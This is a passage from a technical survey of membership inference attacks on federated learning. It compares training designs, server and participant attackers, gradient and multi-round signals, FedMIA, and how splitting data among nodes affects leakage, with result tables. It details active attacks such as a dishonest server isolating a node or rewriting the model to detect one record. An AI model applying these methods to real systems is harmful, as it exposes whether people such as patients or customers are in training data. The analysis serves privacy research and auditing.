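1. The server sends the current global model to the nodes.
2. Each node trains it on its own records for one or more passes.
3. Each node sends back the resulting local model.
4. The server averages the local models, with more weight for nodes that hold more records.

The new global model is

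θ = Σ (n_k / N) × θ_k,

where θ_k is the list of parameters that node k returns, n_k is the number of records it holds, and N is the number of records on all nodes together. Suppose four nodes hold 10,000 records each, so that each has a weight of one quarter, and they return the values 0.50, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.49 for one parameter. Its new value is 0.52.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning*, note that gradient sharing is essentially a special case of federated averaging. If a node takes a single step on all its records, the model it received minus the model it returned equals the gradient times the step size. After many local steps, the server sees only their combined effect, which makes an attack harder.

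In sequential training, each node trains the model and passes it to the next without any averaging. After the last node, the model returns to the first for another cycle. Each node sees the model its predecessor sent but not the one its predecessor received, so it cannot isolate the changes caused by the predecessor's records. Two nodes on either side of a third can isolate that node's changes if they collude, by subtracting the model one of them sent from the model the other received.

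Gossip learning also has no server. Each node trains, sends its model directly to a few neighbours and averages what it receives from them. A neighbour sees one node's own model, as the server does in federated averaging, although only for the nodes it is connected to. (Whether this arrangement leaks less overall is a separate question with its own experiments.)

| | What a node sends | Who sees one node's own contribution | What the other nodes see |
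|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sharing | The gradient for one batch, at every step | The server | The shared model after every step |
| Federated averaging | Its whole model, once per round | The server | The averaged model, once per round |
| Sequential training | Its whole model, to the next node | Two colluding neighbours | The model as the previous node left it, once per cycle |
| Gossip learning | Its whole model, to its neighbours | Its neighbours | The models of their own neighbours |

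### Outsider, participant and server

An outsider has only the finished model, or only its answers to queries, much like the attackers in earlier sections. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Res-MIA*, attacked a finished model that ten nodes, each with 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, had trained by federated averaging. A loss-based attack had an AUC of 0.75. Their own attack lowers a photograph's resolution in five steps and measures how quickly the model's confidence drops, because it drops faster for members. It reached an AUC of 0.88, but at a threshold that caught 80% of members it wrongly flagged 19% of non-members. The method depends on fine image detail, so it has no obvious equivalent for a table like Purchase.

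A participant in federated averaging receives the global model in every round and knows what their own node sent. In the example above, the participant at the first node can subtract their own 0.50 and work out that the other three nodes returned about 0.527 on average, but cannot tell which of them moved the value most. With only two nodes, the subtraction gives the other node's model exactly, so the participant knows as much as the server.

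The server sees every local model before averaging and knows which node sent it, so it can tell that the 0.60 came from the third node. It can therefore test whether a record is in one particular node's data, whereas an outsider or a participant in a larger group can usually test only whether some node holds it. If the nodes are hospitals, the server can also learn where a patient was treated. Identifying the node has its own difficulty, because the global model carries each node's training over to the others. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a node's model treats records held by other nodes more like its own members than it does records from outside the group.

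A passive attacker follows the protocol and only analyses the information it receives. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) assumes a passive server and notes that it needs only the information its role entitles it to. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) observes that passive participants are hard to detect because their messages follow the rules, so a server that inspects the size or direction of updates finds nothing unusual. An active attacker alters what it sends, which leaves traces, but it can keep the changes small enough to pass the checks that some servers use to filter out unusual updates.

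### Why members' gradients shrink

Nasr and colleagues built their white-box attack on the gradient of a single record, which anyone with the model's parameters can calculate.

Training moves the parameters until the average gradient over the training set is close to zero. This can happen even if individual records have large gradients, as long as they cancel out. But a network with many more parameters than records can fit each member separately, so that each member's own gradient shrinks. The gradients of non-members need not shrink. Nasr and colleagues plotted the size of the last-layer gradients during training on Purchase-100 and found that it fell for members but not for non-members.

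In the last layer, the gradient has a simple form. For the weights that lead to class c, it is

(p_c − y_c) × h,

where p_c is the predicted probability of that class, y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and h is the list of values that reach the last layer. If the network gives a customer's correct class a probability of 0.6, the gradient for that class is −0.4 × h. At 0.99 it is −0.01 × h, forty times smaller for the same h. The gradient therefore contains the confidence that a black-box attacker sees, combined with internal values that a black-box attacker does not see.

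Nasr and colleagues trained an attack model on these gradients, each layer's outputs, the loss and the correct class. A separate part of the attack model processes each kind of input, and a final part combines the results into one membership score. The table compares attack accuracy with and without gradients. The gap attack labels every correctly classified record a member, and its column is calculated from the training and test accuracies.

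| Target model | Training / test accuracy | Gap attack | Outputs only | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 100% / 80% | 60.0% | 67.6% | 73.4% |
| Texas hospital data | 81.6% / 52% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 99% / 44% | 77.5% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 89% / 73% | 58.0% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100% / 82% | 59.0% | 67.7% | 74.3% |

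On Purchase-100, using gradients raised the attack's accuracy by almost six points from 67.6%. Using the outputs of the hidden layers without gradients did not raise it. On AlexNet, an image network, nearly all of the gradient signal came from the last layer, and an attack that used only that layer's gradients was 75.1% accurate.

In the AlexNet row, the learned attack was less accurate, even with gradients, than the gap attack should be, so the attack model did not make full use of its inputs. The figures for the other models may understate the leak for the same reason.

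Nasr and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows none of the training set in advance, rather than half of it. This attacker compresses the same inputs into a single score for each record, splits the scores into two clusters and labels the cluster with the smaller gradients as members. On Purchase-100, this attack was 71.0% accurate, compared with 68.2% for a white-box attack trained on a shadow model. Knowing half of the training set in advance improved accuracy by only about two points.

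### Why several snapshots help

A finished model can have a low loss on a record either because it trained on that record or because the record is easy to classify. An attacker can use earlier versions of the model to tell these cases apart, even when the finished model gives the correct class the same probability for a record of each kind.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Slope per round |
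|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.185 |
| Easy non-member | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.025 |

An attacker with only the last model cannot tell them apart. The slope of the best-fitting straight line differs by a factor of seven. The early rounds provide a rough version of the baseline that LiRA gets from shadow models, without any extra training.

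Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, use this slope as their membership score. With CIFAR-100 photographs spread over four nodes, the slope identified 54.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% when they tested the nodes' local models. A loss-type attack on the final model identified 5.1%, and the best gradient-based attack identified 6.6%. The network was badly overfitted, with a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 34%. On CIFAR-10, where test accuracy was 72%, the slope identified 12.9% of members and the next best method identified 2.8%. Calculating the slopes took about half as long as a round of local training, whereas the gradient-based attacks took 373 times as long.

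The slope attack also works for participants, because they receive the global model in every round. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, Chang and colleagues identified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members from the global models and 9.2% from the local ones. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 27.2% and 43.2%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, they identified more CIFAR-100 members from the global models than from the local ones. They suspect this is because confidence fluctuates less from round to round after averaging.

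Nasr and colleagues found that a server attacking AlexNet was more accurate when it used snapshots from later rounds of training. With snapshots from five rounds, the attack's accuracy was 57.4% when the rounds ranged from 5 to 25 and 85.1% when they ranged from 100 to 300. They explain that a network learns general features first and fits outliers later, so the late rounds contain most of the information about individuals.

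Snapshots can reveal when a record entered the training set, as well as whether it did. In another test, Nasr and colleagues trained a Purchase-100 network on 60% of its training set, then updated it with the remaining 40%. An attacker with both versions could tell the original members from the newly added ones with 64.4% accuracy.

### Four nodes training on Purchase-100

In their federated experiment, Nasr and colleagues gave each of four participants 10,000 Purchase-100 records, with no overlap. Each participant made one pass over its data per round, for 100 rounds. To save computing power, the attacker used only rounds 40, 60, 80, 90 and 100. The attack model trained on 5,000 known members and 5,000 non-members, and the passive attacks were tested on another 5,000 of each. The table gives attack accuracy for this and other targets.

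| Attacker | Purchase-100 | Texas | CIFAR-100, AlexNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, passive | 65.8% | 62.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| Participant, raising the loss | 69.8% | 66.4% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Server, passive | 72.4% | 66.4% | 85.1% | 79.2% |
| Server, raising the loss | 75.4% | 69.5% | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| Server, isolating a node | 75.3% | 69.3% | 89.0% | 84.3% |
| Server, doing both | 82.5% | 71.7% | 92.1% | 87.3% |

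The passive server does better than the passive participant because it receives each node's model before it is averaged with the other three. Even with five snapshots, its attack accuracy of 72.4% is slightly below the 73.4% for the single Purchase-100 model. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which reduces the influence of each node. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because the single model had 20,000 training records and each node had only 10,000.

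To raise the loss on a suspected record x, the attacker changes the parameters in the direction opposite to training:

W ← W + γ × (gradient of the loss on x),

where γ sets the strength of the push. A participant does this before uploading their model, and can do it for many records at once. The averaged model is then worse at classifying x. If some node has x in its training set, that node's next round of training sharply reduces the loss on x again. If no node has it, nothing corrects the damage, and the gradient on x keeps growing as the attacker repeats the push in every round. The attacker thus widens a difference that would otherwise be small. The participant's push loses strength in the average, where it has a weight of one quarter, while the server can alter the global model itself after averaging.

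Isolation removes the dilution altogether. The server stops sending the target node the averaged model and lets it continue from its own. The node trains alone on 10,000 records and fits them more closely, as a small separate model would. Combining isolation with the push adds ten percentage points to the passive server's accuracy on Purchase-100, more than on any other target, probably because the isolated node's corrections to x come only from its own data. Nodes could detect isolation by comparing the models they receive, but in the usual set-up they communicate only with the server.

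Nasr and colleagues tested the active attacks on only 100 members and 100 non-members. An accuracy of about 70% on 200 records has a standard error of about three points, as large as the gain from raising the loss. That gain is probably real, because it was between 2.9 and 4.5 points in all eight comparisons. For Purchase-100, they report only the accuracy of these federated attacks, not the TPR at a low FPR.

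### A server that rewrites the model

Pichler and colleagues describe an attack that takes the server one round of training and does not require it to know any members beforehand. To test whether a node trained on a record x, the server runs x through the early layers of the network, notes the four largest outputs, and sets a few units in the later layers to respond only when those values recur almost exactly. Units that do not respond have a gradient of zero, so local training leaves their parameters unchanged. If the node returns a different value for any of these parameters, the server concludes that the node trained on x.

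The attack made no mistakes in the main tests, with up to 8,192 photographs on the node and 400 runs for each setting. The only errors in earlier trials came from duplicate or nearly identical images, and CIFAR-100 has 14 exact duplicates. A table of yes-or-no entries would presumably have more, since two customers who bought the same single item have identical rows.

Pichler and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. The attack requires knowing the node's batch size and training algorithm, and it can check only one record per round, using a model with most of its later weights set to zero. Such a model can't classify properly, so testing it before training would reveal a problem. In their example, though, a phone company writes both the server software and the app, and its customers would have no reason to run such a test.

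### FedMIA: the other nodes as a comparison group

Most servers would not know thousands of a node's records in advance, so *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, CVPR 2025) uses the updates from the other nodes instead. If the nodes hold different records, at most one of them trained on a given record x, and the updates from the rest are examples of updates made without it. The attacker is a passive server that follows these steps for each record x and target node.

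1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on x for the current global model, and measure how closely its direction matches each node's update (the cosine similarity). A node that trained on x will have moved the parameters partly in the direction that x calls for.
2. Fit a bell curve to the similarities of the nodes other than the target.
3. Find the share of this curve that lies below the target node's similarity.
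4. Average this share over all rounds, and label x a member of the target node's data if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the other nodes' similarities have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.004, and the target node's is 0.014. The target is then one standard deviation above the mean, with 84% of the normal curve below it. In one round, this is weak evidence. But a non-member's share varies around 50%, and if the rounds were independent, its average over 300 rounds would usually be within a few points of 50%, so a member with an average of 84% would stand out. Real rounds are not independent, so averaging helps less than this, but it still helps.

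The design resembles offline LiRA, with the other nodes' models serving as the out-models. The attacker does not have to train them, and they match the target better than most shadow models do because they started the round from the same global model. However, an attacker with only a few nodes to compare gets a poor estimate of the curve.

Another node may hold x, which would distort the curve, so Zhu and colleagues drop any node whose similarity is more than three standard deviations above the others' mean. This rule can never apply in their standard set-up of ten nodes, because none of the nine other values can lie more than √8, or about 2.8, standard deviations from the mean when the mean and standard deviation include the outlier. The rule needs at least twelve nodes. Its absence probably does little harm. If another node holds x, the target node does not, and the outlier raises the mean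 and widens the curve, which correctly makes the target look less like the owner.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on photographs from CIFAR-100, the skin-disease collection DermNet and, for an image-generating model, Tiny-ImageNet, but not on Purchase. Their comparisons show what each part of the attack contributes. The table gives the true-positive rate (TPR) at a false-positive rate of 0.1% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, with ten nodes and 300 rounds.

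| Signal | Without combining rounds | Over many rounds | Over many rounds, compared with other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2% | 25.3% | 53.8% |
| Direction of the gradient | 7.3% | 54.7% | 67.0% |

Most of the success comes from combining rounds. The comparison group adds another 12 points for the gradient signal and 28 for the loss. The benefit is less certain elsewhere. On DermNet with a ResNet network, FedMIA found 31.8% of members with the gradient signal and 35.6% with the loss, while an older attack that tracks the loss over the rounds found 32.2%. Against the image generators, FedMIA found 2% to 5% of members.

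When Zhu and colleagues gave the nodes very different mixes of classes, FedMIA's TPR on CIFAR-100 rose to more than 98%. Part of this result has little to do with memorisation. If only one node holds any pictures of tractors, an attacker can tell from the label alone where a tractor picture came from. Chang and colleagues, who attacked the global models instead, found that the average risk fell as the nodes' data became more different, although some nodes were much more exposed than others.

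FedMIA doesn't work if the nodes encrypt their updates so that the server learns only the sum (secure aggregation), because the server then has neither the target node's update nor the other nodes' updates to compare it with. Zhu and colleagues accept this limit, but point out that secure aggregation requires extra computing and communication.

### Newer attacks

Bai, Liu and colleagues ran seven attacks that use information from many training rounds on the same federated CIFAR-100 model, which had ten nodes and a test accuracy of 46%. FedMIA had an AUC of 0.82 with the gradient signal and 0.72 with the loss. Chang and colleagues' slope attack reached 0.80 with the loss and 0.71 with the confidence. SeqMIA, which also follows how the model's response to a record changes during training, had the highest AUC, 0.89.

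The ranking of attacks on photographs may not hold for shopping records. The survey *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) describes an attack that uses the probabilities the models give to a record. On CIFAR-100, it was more accurate than Nasr and colleagues' earlier attack with both AlexNet and DenseNet, but on Purchase it was less accurate.

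## Does attack success rise or fall as the data are split among more nodes?

Published experiments disagree. When Nasr and colleagues raised the number of participants training an image classifier from two to five, the accuracy of a passive participant's attack fell from 89.0% to 67.2%. Jansen (2022), in *About the effect of white-box membership inference attacks on federated learning*, ran the same attack with up to 25 participants and reports that accuracy rose to as much as 84.85%. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers hold constant while adding nodes and in which model the attacker sees.

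A researcher can go from 3 nodes to 15 while keeping either the total number of records or each node's share fixed. With a fixed total of 10,000 records, each node's share falls from 3,333 to 666, as when a company divides one customer table among more branches. Each node then has less to train on and is more likely to overfit. With a fixed share of 3,333 records, the total grows from 10,000 to 50,000, as when a group of hospitals admits new members, and the shared model has more to train on.

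### A toy model with nothing but averages

Suppose each node publishes only the average of its records instead of training a classifier. For the Purchase data, this average is the share of the node's customers who bought each of the 600 items. The attacker has a record x and knows the average of the whole population. To simplify the arithmetic, we rescale each column to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the population, and assume the columns are independent.

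The attacker multiplies each entry of x by the published average for that column and adds up the products:

T = Σ x_j × a_j,

where a_j is the average of column j over M records and the sum runs over d columns.

If x is a non-member, it is independent of the average, so each product has mean zero. An average over M records has variance 1/M, so each product does too. The sum of the d products has variance d/M and standard deviation √(d/M).

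If x is a member, it makes up one part in M of the average. That adds x_j² / M to each product, or 1/M on average, and moves the whole sum up by d/M. The spread hardly changes. The scores of members and non-members therefore differ by

(d/M) / √(d/M) = √(d/M)

standard deviations. With bell-shaped scores and a threshold halfway between the two means, attack accuracy is Φ(½ √(d/M)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

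For d = 600, the average of 10,000 records gives a difference of 0.24 standard deviations and an attack accuracy of about 0.55. When the records are split among 15 nodes, the average of one node's 666 records gives a difference of 0.95 standard deviations and an accuracy of about 0.68.

This is a small version of Homer and colleagues' genetic test. With 300,000 independent positions in the genome and 1,000 people in the pool, the difference would be about 17 standard deviations. Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues (2021) make the same comparison in *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging*, where they describe a trained network as a summary statistic of its data.

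The next table applies the formula to both designs. The server sees each node's own average, while an outsider sees only the average over all nodes.

| What stays fixed | Nodes | Records per node | Attack accuracy, one node's average | Attack accuracy, average over all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Total of 10,000 | 3 | 3,333 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Total of 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
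| Total of 10,000 | 15 | 666 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Share of 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Share of 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Share of 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Share of 1,000 | 15 | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Adding nodes can raise the risk of membership inference, lower it or leave it unchanged. A participant can subtract their own contribution, so the risk they pose falls between that of the server and that of an outsider.

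The toy model omits several features of real data and training. Real purchases are correlated, and an attacker who ignores the correlations between columns separates members less well than the formula predicts. The model also ignores labels, which a classifier learns from. If nodes published one average per class, M would be the number of records in the class, and 10,000 records in 100 classes would already give an attack accuracy of 0.89. Most importantly, the formula doesn't account for how a network passes over the same records many times, memorises unusual ones and can forget them again when it trains on other data. The formula can therefore help predict the direction of an effect, but it predicts the size poorly.

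Experiments with real classifiers support the direction for M. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), an attack on one node's own CIFAR-10 model had a precision of 70.4% when the node had 5,000 photographs, 65.8% with 10,000 and 60.6% with 50,000. Starting from 70.4%, the toy formula would predict 64.8% and 56.7%, so the real leak shrinks somewhat more slowly. In *Stolen Memories* (2019), the attacker's advantage on the Adult census table dropped below 4 points as the training data grew from 6,105 records to 48,841. *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration* (2023) reports a strong negative correlation, in federated training, between the size of a node's dataset and the success of the low-loss attack. *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) proves, under its assumptions,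 that the leak goes to zero as the training set grows.

*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) also supports the averaging half of the model. It analyses what a server can learn when it receives only the sum of the nodes' updates, and treats the other nodes' contributions as a mask over any single node's update.

### Ten thousand Purchase records, passed from node to node

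Pustozerova and Mayer (2020) ran the most direct test on Purchase data in *Information Leaks in Federated Learning*. They used k-means to cluster a fixed total of 10,000 records into 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes, then split the records randomly and equally among 3, 10 or 15 nodes. The nodes passed a small network (one hidden layer of 128 units, with dropout) along in a fixed order for five cycles. Each node trained it for 100 passes over its own records in one series of experiments and 200 in another.

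The attacker is a participant who follows the rules. They train ten shadow models with the same structure on Purchase records that no node holds, then train an attack model that takes the prediction vector and the correct class as input. Half of the test records are members, and no node trained on the other half.

The table gives the attack's accuracy on the model at the end of the last cycle, with the classifier's test accuracy in brackets. The second column is for a single model trained on all 10,000 records in one place.

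| Task and passes per node | One place | 3 nodes | 10 nodes | 15 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-10, 100 passes | 0.614 (0.781) | 0.554 (0.699) | 0.598 (0.782) | 0.616 (0.782) |
| Purchase-20, 100 passes | 0.653 (0.726) | 0.577 (0.700) | 0.636 (0.720) | 0.654 (0.702) |
| Purchase-50, 100 passes | 0.728 (0.645) | 0.656 (0.666) | 0.716 (0.648) | 0.709 (0.599) |
| Purchase-100, 100 passes | 0.771 (0.567) | 0.713 (0.578) | 0.724 (0.527) | 0.700 (0.471) |
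| Purchase-10, 200 passes | 0.614 (0.781) | 0.594 (0.726) | 0.604 (0.768) | 0.615 (0.771) |
| Purchase-20, 200 passes | 0.653 (0.726) | 0.634 (0.711) | 0.663 (0.693) | 0.682 (0.683) |
| Purchase-50, 200 passes | 0.728 (0.645) | 0.713 (0.659) | 0.708 (0.599) | 0.714 (0.589) |
| Purchase-100, 200 passes | 0.771 (0.567) | 0.739 (0.561) | 0.745 (0.477) | 0.691 (0.424) |

Pustozerova and Mayer conclude that attack accuracy generally increases with the number of nodes, and they attribute this to overfitting on smaller shares of the data. Their table only partly supports this trend. From 3 to 10 nodes, attack accuracy rises in seven of the eight rows. From 10 to 15, it rises in five and falls in three. On Purchase-100, it is lower with 15 nodes than with 3 in both series.

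The comparison with training in one place supports the summary less well. Going from one place to 3 nodes lowers attack accuracy in all eight rows. Of the 24 distributed results, 19 are below the figure for the single model, and the five exceptions are all on the tasks with 10 or 20 classes. The largest excess is 0.682 against 0.653. For someone who sees only the finished model, distributing these records mostly reduced the leak, and splitting them among more nodes increased it again. Pustozerova and Mayer give one figure per setting and no measure of variation over repeated runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

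### The model just after a node has trained

The claim that more nodes mean more risk fits another of their measurements much better. They also attacked the first node's records after each step of the sequence, and the attack was most accurate immediately after that node had trained. With three nodes and 200 passes, accuracy at that point reached about 0.80 on Purchase-50, compared with 0.728 for the single model. With ten nodes and only 100 passes, it reached 0.88 on Purchase-100. With 15 nodes, it reached 0.69 on Purchase-10, 0.87 on Purchase-50 and 0.92 on Purchase-100. Accuracy fell step by step as the later nodes trained the model, then jumped again when the model returned to the first node.

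Precision in the Purchase-100 case was also 0.92, which implies that the attacker caught about 92% of the node's members and wrongly flagged about 8% of non-members. This attack is far stronger than any in the table above, but if one candidate in ten were a member, only 56% of the flagged records would be members.

The two sets of results are compatible. A node with 666 records and 100 classes has six or seven customers per class, and 100 or 200 passes are enough for a network to fit them closely. Training on the next 14 nodes then shifts the parameters towards their customers, so at the end of a cycle the model fits the last node's records best. Adding nodes makes the last node's records easier to recognise, but they become a smaller fraction of all members (a third with 3 nodes, a fifteenth with 15). On Purchase-100, these two effects seem nearly to cancel.

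The final models show signs of forgetting. An attack model should do at least as well as the gap attack. If it did here, the last Purchase-100 model, with an attack accuracy of 0.691 and a test accuracy of 0.424, classified at most 81% of its members correctly, compared with 99% for the single model. A network that forgets its members leaks less about them but is also a worse classifier.

A node's position in the ring therefore matters a great deal. Only the node directly after the target receives the fresh model. In a ring of 15, the node directly before the target receives it after 13 others have trained on it. A 2026 review of attacks on tabular data, *SoK* (not the survey of memorisation with the same short title), repeats the conclusion that the cyclic design is more vulnerable because participants can watch the learning process. This is true for the next node in line and for participants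 who pool the models they receive. For an outsider, the table mostly shows the opposite.

The falling test accuracy also weakens the result. Pustozerova and Mayer write that distributed training did not harm the classifier, which is true on Purchase-10 with 10 or 15 nodes. But on Purchase-100 with 15 nodes, test accuracy was 0.471 after 100 passes per node and 0.424 after 200, compared with 0.567 when the model was trained in one place. They note that the model behind the 0.92 result was about ten points less accurate than the single model. A group of shops would have little reason to keep training in a way that produces such a classifier. But the next node in line could still attack it, even if the group is unhappy with the model and never releases it, because that node receives the fresh copy during training.

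### More participants under a central server

Under federated averaging, no participant receives another node's newly trained model. Nasr and colleagues varied the number of participants in this setup, training AlexNet on CIFAR-100 photographs. The attacker was a participant who only observed the averaged model.

| Participants | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | 89.0% | 78.1% | 76.7% | 67.2% |

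Each participant had 30,000 photographs regardless of how many took part, and in this case the toy model predicts that attack accuracy falls as the group grows. An attacking participant can remove their own contribution, which leaves an average over one other node in a group of two and over four others in a group of five. If the shares did not overlap, the difference between members and non-members would shrink in proportion to 1/√(number of other nodes). Attack accuracy would then fall from 89.0% with two participants to 81%, 76% and 73% with three, four and five, not far from the measured figures.

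The shares did overlap, however, because CIFAR-100 is too small to give several participants 30,000 photographs each. If everyone drew at random from the same 50,000 training photographs, any two participants shared about 18,000, and with five participants a typical photograph was in three of the shares. Overlap limits how far averaging can hide a record. In the toy model, the attack would stay above 80% with this much overlap, so dilution cannot fully explain the fall to 67%. Averaging networks that trained separately may also remove some of what each one memorised. Some of the difference may be chance. In their main results, Nasr and colleagues give 73.1% for four participants in what appears to be the same experiment, and they don't explain the gap to 76.7%. The 22-point drop is too large to dismiss as chance, but the size of each step is imprecise.

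*EdgeLeakage* (2024) reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-10. As the number of clients rose from two to five, one attack's accuracy fell from 83% to 40%, while an attack labelled "one-to-one" stayed above 82%. If half of the test records were members, 40% is worse than guessing, which means that the signal was being interpreted the wrong way round. An attacker could then have reversed every answer and been right 60% of the time.

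Active attackers also lose influence in a larger group. In *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), a single malicious participant was less successful on the Texas hospital data as the group grew from 8 to 30 participants, because the attacker's manipulated update made up a smaller part of the average.

### The same data cut into smaller shares under a server

Ahamed, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in the Mitigation of Membership Inference Attack in Federated Learning*, divided four image datasets evenly among 2, 5 or 10 clients, keeping the total amount of data fixed. They trained two standard networks by federated averaging and let an outsider query the finished model. Neither test accuracy nor attack accuracy was clearly related to the number of clients. As training progressed, the attack's success rose with test accuracy, along much the same curve for every number of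 clients. This matches the flat column in the toy model, where an outsider sees an average over the same records however many nodes hold them.

They then repeated the test ten times with a small network and up to 50 clients. With more clients, the model learned more slowly but overfitted less and ended up slightly more accurate. The larger networks showed no such gain. If a developer stops training after a set number of rounds, a model trained by more clients can therefore look safer simply because it is less fully trained.

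That caution applies to Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026), *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*. They compared three ways of training classifiers on aerial and satellite images, namely training in one place, federated averaging over ten rounds, and nodes training alone. They attacked the classifiers with LiRA, using 31 shadow models.

| Dataset and training | Classifier's accuracy | LiRA, AUC | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
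|---|---|---|---|
| UC-Merced, one place | 0.971 | 0.785 | 8.7% |
| UC-Merced, 10 nodes, averaged | 0.873 | 0.695 | 7.6% |
| UC-Merced, 10 nodes, each alone | 0.791 | 0.565 | 5.7% |
| AID, one place | 0.934 | 0.689 | 7.1% |
| AID, 20 nodes, averaged | 0.844 | 0.600 | 6.3% |
| AID, 20 nodes, each alone | 0.712 | 0.542 | 5.3% |

Averaging lowered the attack's AUC by nine points on both datasets. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by nine or ten points, so part of the protection may come from the model having learned less. At the low false-positive rate, the attack's true-positive rate fell by only about one percentage point.

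Nodes that trained alone appear to leak least, which is odd because a node with a tenth of the data should overfit and leak more about its own records. The test may be treating every node's records as members. With ten nodes, nine in ten of those "members" would never have reached the model under attack, and even a perfect attack would have an AUC of about 0.55. With twenty nodes, the limit would be about 0.53. The measured values are close to these limits, so a model trained by one node may look private only because the score includes other nodes' records.

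Duong and colleagues also tested a scheme that is close to the toy model. Instead of parameters, each node sends the server the average feature vector of each class, with 128 numbers per vector. LiRA was weaker against the resulting classifiers than after ordinary averaging, with an AUC of 0.653 on UC-Merced. But they attacked only the classifiers' outputs. A server that receives the averages could attack them directly, and on UC-Merced a node had at most seven images per class. By the formula, that attack would almost always be right if the 128 features were independent. Features in a real network are far from independent, so the attack would be less accurate, but it should still be tested.

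Gupta and colleagues had eight nodes train networks to estimate a person's age from a brain scan, and found a similar drop in attack accuracy compared with training in one place. The attacker was one of the eight nodes and used the models from the last five rounds. When the nodes had equal numbers of scans and a similar mix of ages, attack accuracy averaged 60% for one type of network and 58% for another. The best attacks on networks trained in one place reached 78% and 83%, although those attackers had more known members to learn from. Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to averaging, which limits overfitting, and to the slow training of federated models. They also report that the attack improved with every further round. When the nodes differed strongly in size and age mix, attacks worked on only about 25 of the 56 possible pairs of attacker and target, but accuracy reached 80% for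 some pairs.

### Groups of 25 and 100

Until a few years ago, researchers doubted that these attacks worked beyond a handful of nodes. *Cerberus* (2022), a study of organisations that jointly predict attacks on their computer networks, observes that earlier successes all involved small groups, because the signal from any one participant weakens as others join. It tested Nasr and colleagues' membership inference attack with at most five organisations, and a second attack did not work with more than three.

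Jansen's result with up to 25 participants runs against that expectation. Attack accuracy rises when a fixed total of data is split among more nodes and the attacker sees each node's own model, because the shares shrink, each local model overfits more, and nothing dilutes the overfitting before the model reaches the server. The toy model predicts the opposite for a passive participant who faces a growing number of equal shares. The figure of 84.85% is also the highest value that Jansen reports, so it is less informative about a typical group of 25 than an average would be.

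Mulder (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Federated Learning Optimisation Protocols*, tested up to 100 clients on datasets including Purchase-100. A single client could still attack successfully when the group used certain alternatives to federated averaging, such as FedAdam, which have more elaborate rules for updating the model. These methods fitted the training data better overall than federated averaging but had a larger generalisation error, and their models were more overconfident, which made members easier to distinguish from non-members. Mulder also built an attack on the extra variables that some of these methods keep from round to round, which members and non-members change in different ways. The way the server combines the nodes' updates can therefore matter as much as the number of nodes.

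### Recent results on Purchase-100

The newest Purchase experiments keep the number of nodes constant. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez (2025), in *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning*, gave three participants 10,000 Purchase-100 records each and trained for 20 rounds, with five local passes per round. Their attack tracks the model's confidence in a record over the rounds and learns the typical pattern from a shadow model, without needing any known members of the target's data.

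| Attacker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server, passive | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Server, isolating the target | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Participant, passive | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

These accuracies are close to what Nasr and colleagues measured with four participants, 72.4% for a passive server and 65.8% for a passive participant. The set-ups are unusually similar, with the same layer sizes, number of records per node (10,000) and total passes over each record (100). But they differ in the number of participants, the attack and what the attacker knows in advance, so the small gaps in accuracy do not show the effect of adding a fourth node.

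Such an attack is still weak at singling people out, since a passive server with a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.64 wrongly flags about half of the non-members. On CIFAR-100, the same server had an accuracy of 0.87 and the participant 0.74, a much wider gap than on Purchase. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez suggest that gradients in large image networks retain more information about individual records, which a server sees and a participant largely does not.

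They also found why earlier figures for this attack had been so high. The original program reshuffled the records each round, so a row meant to track the model's confidence on one customer over time mixed values from several customers. After they rewrote the attack, it still worked, but less well than its inventors had reported.

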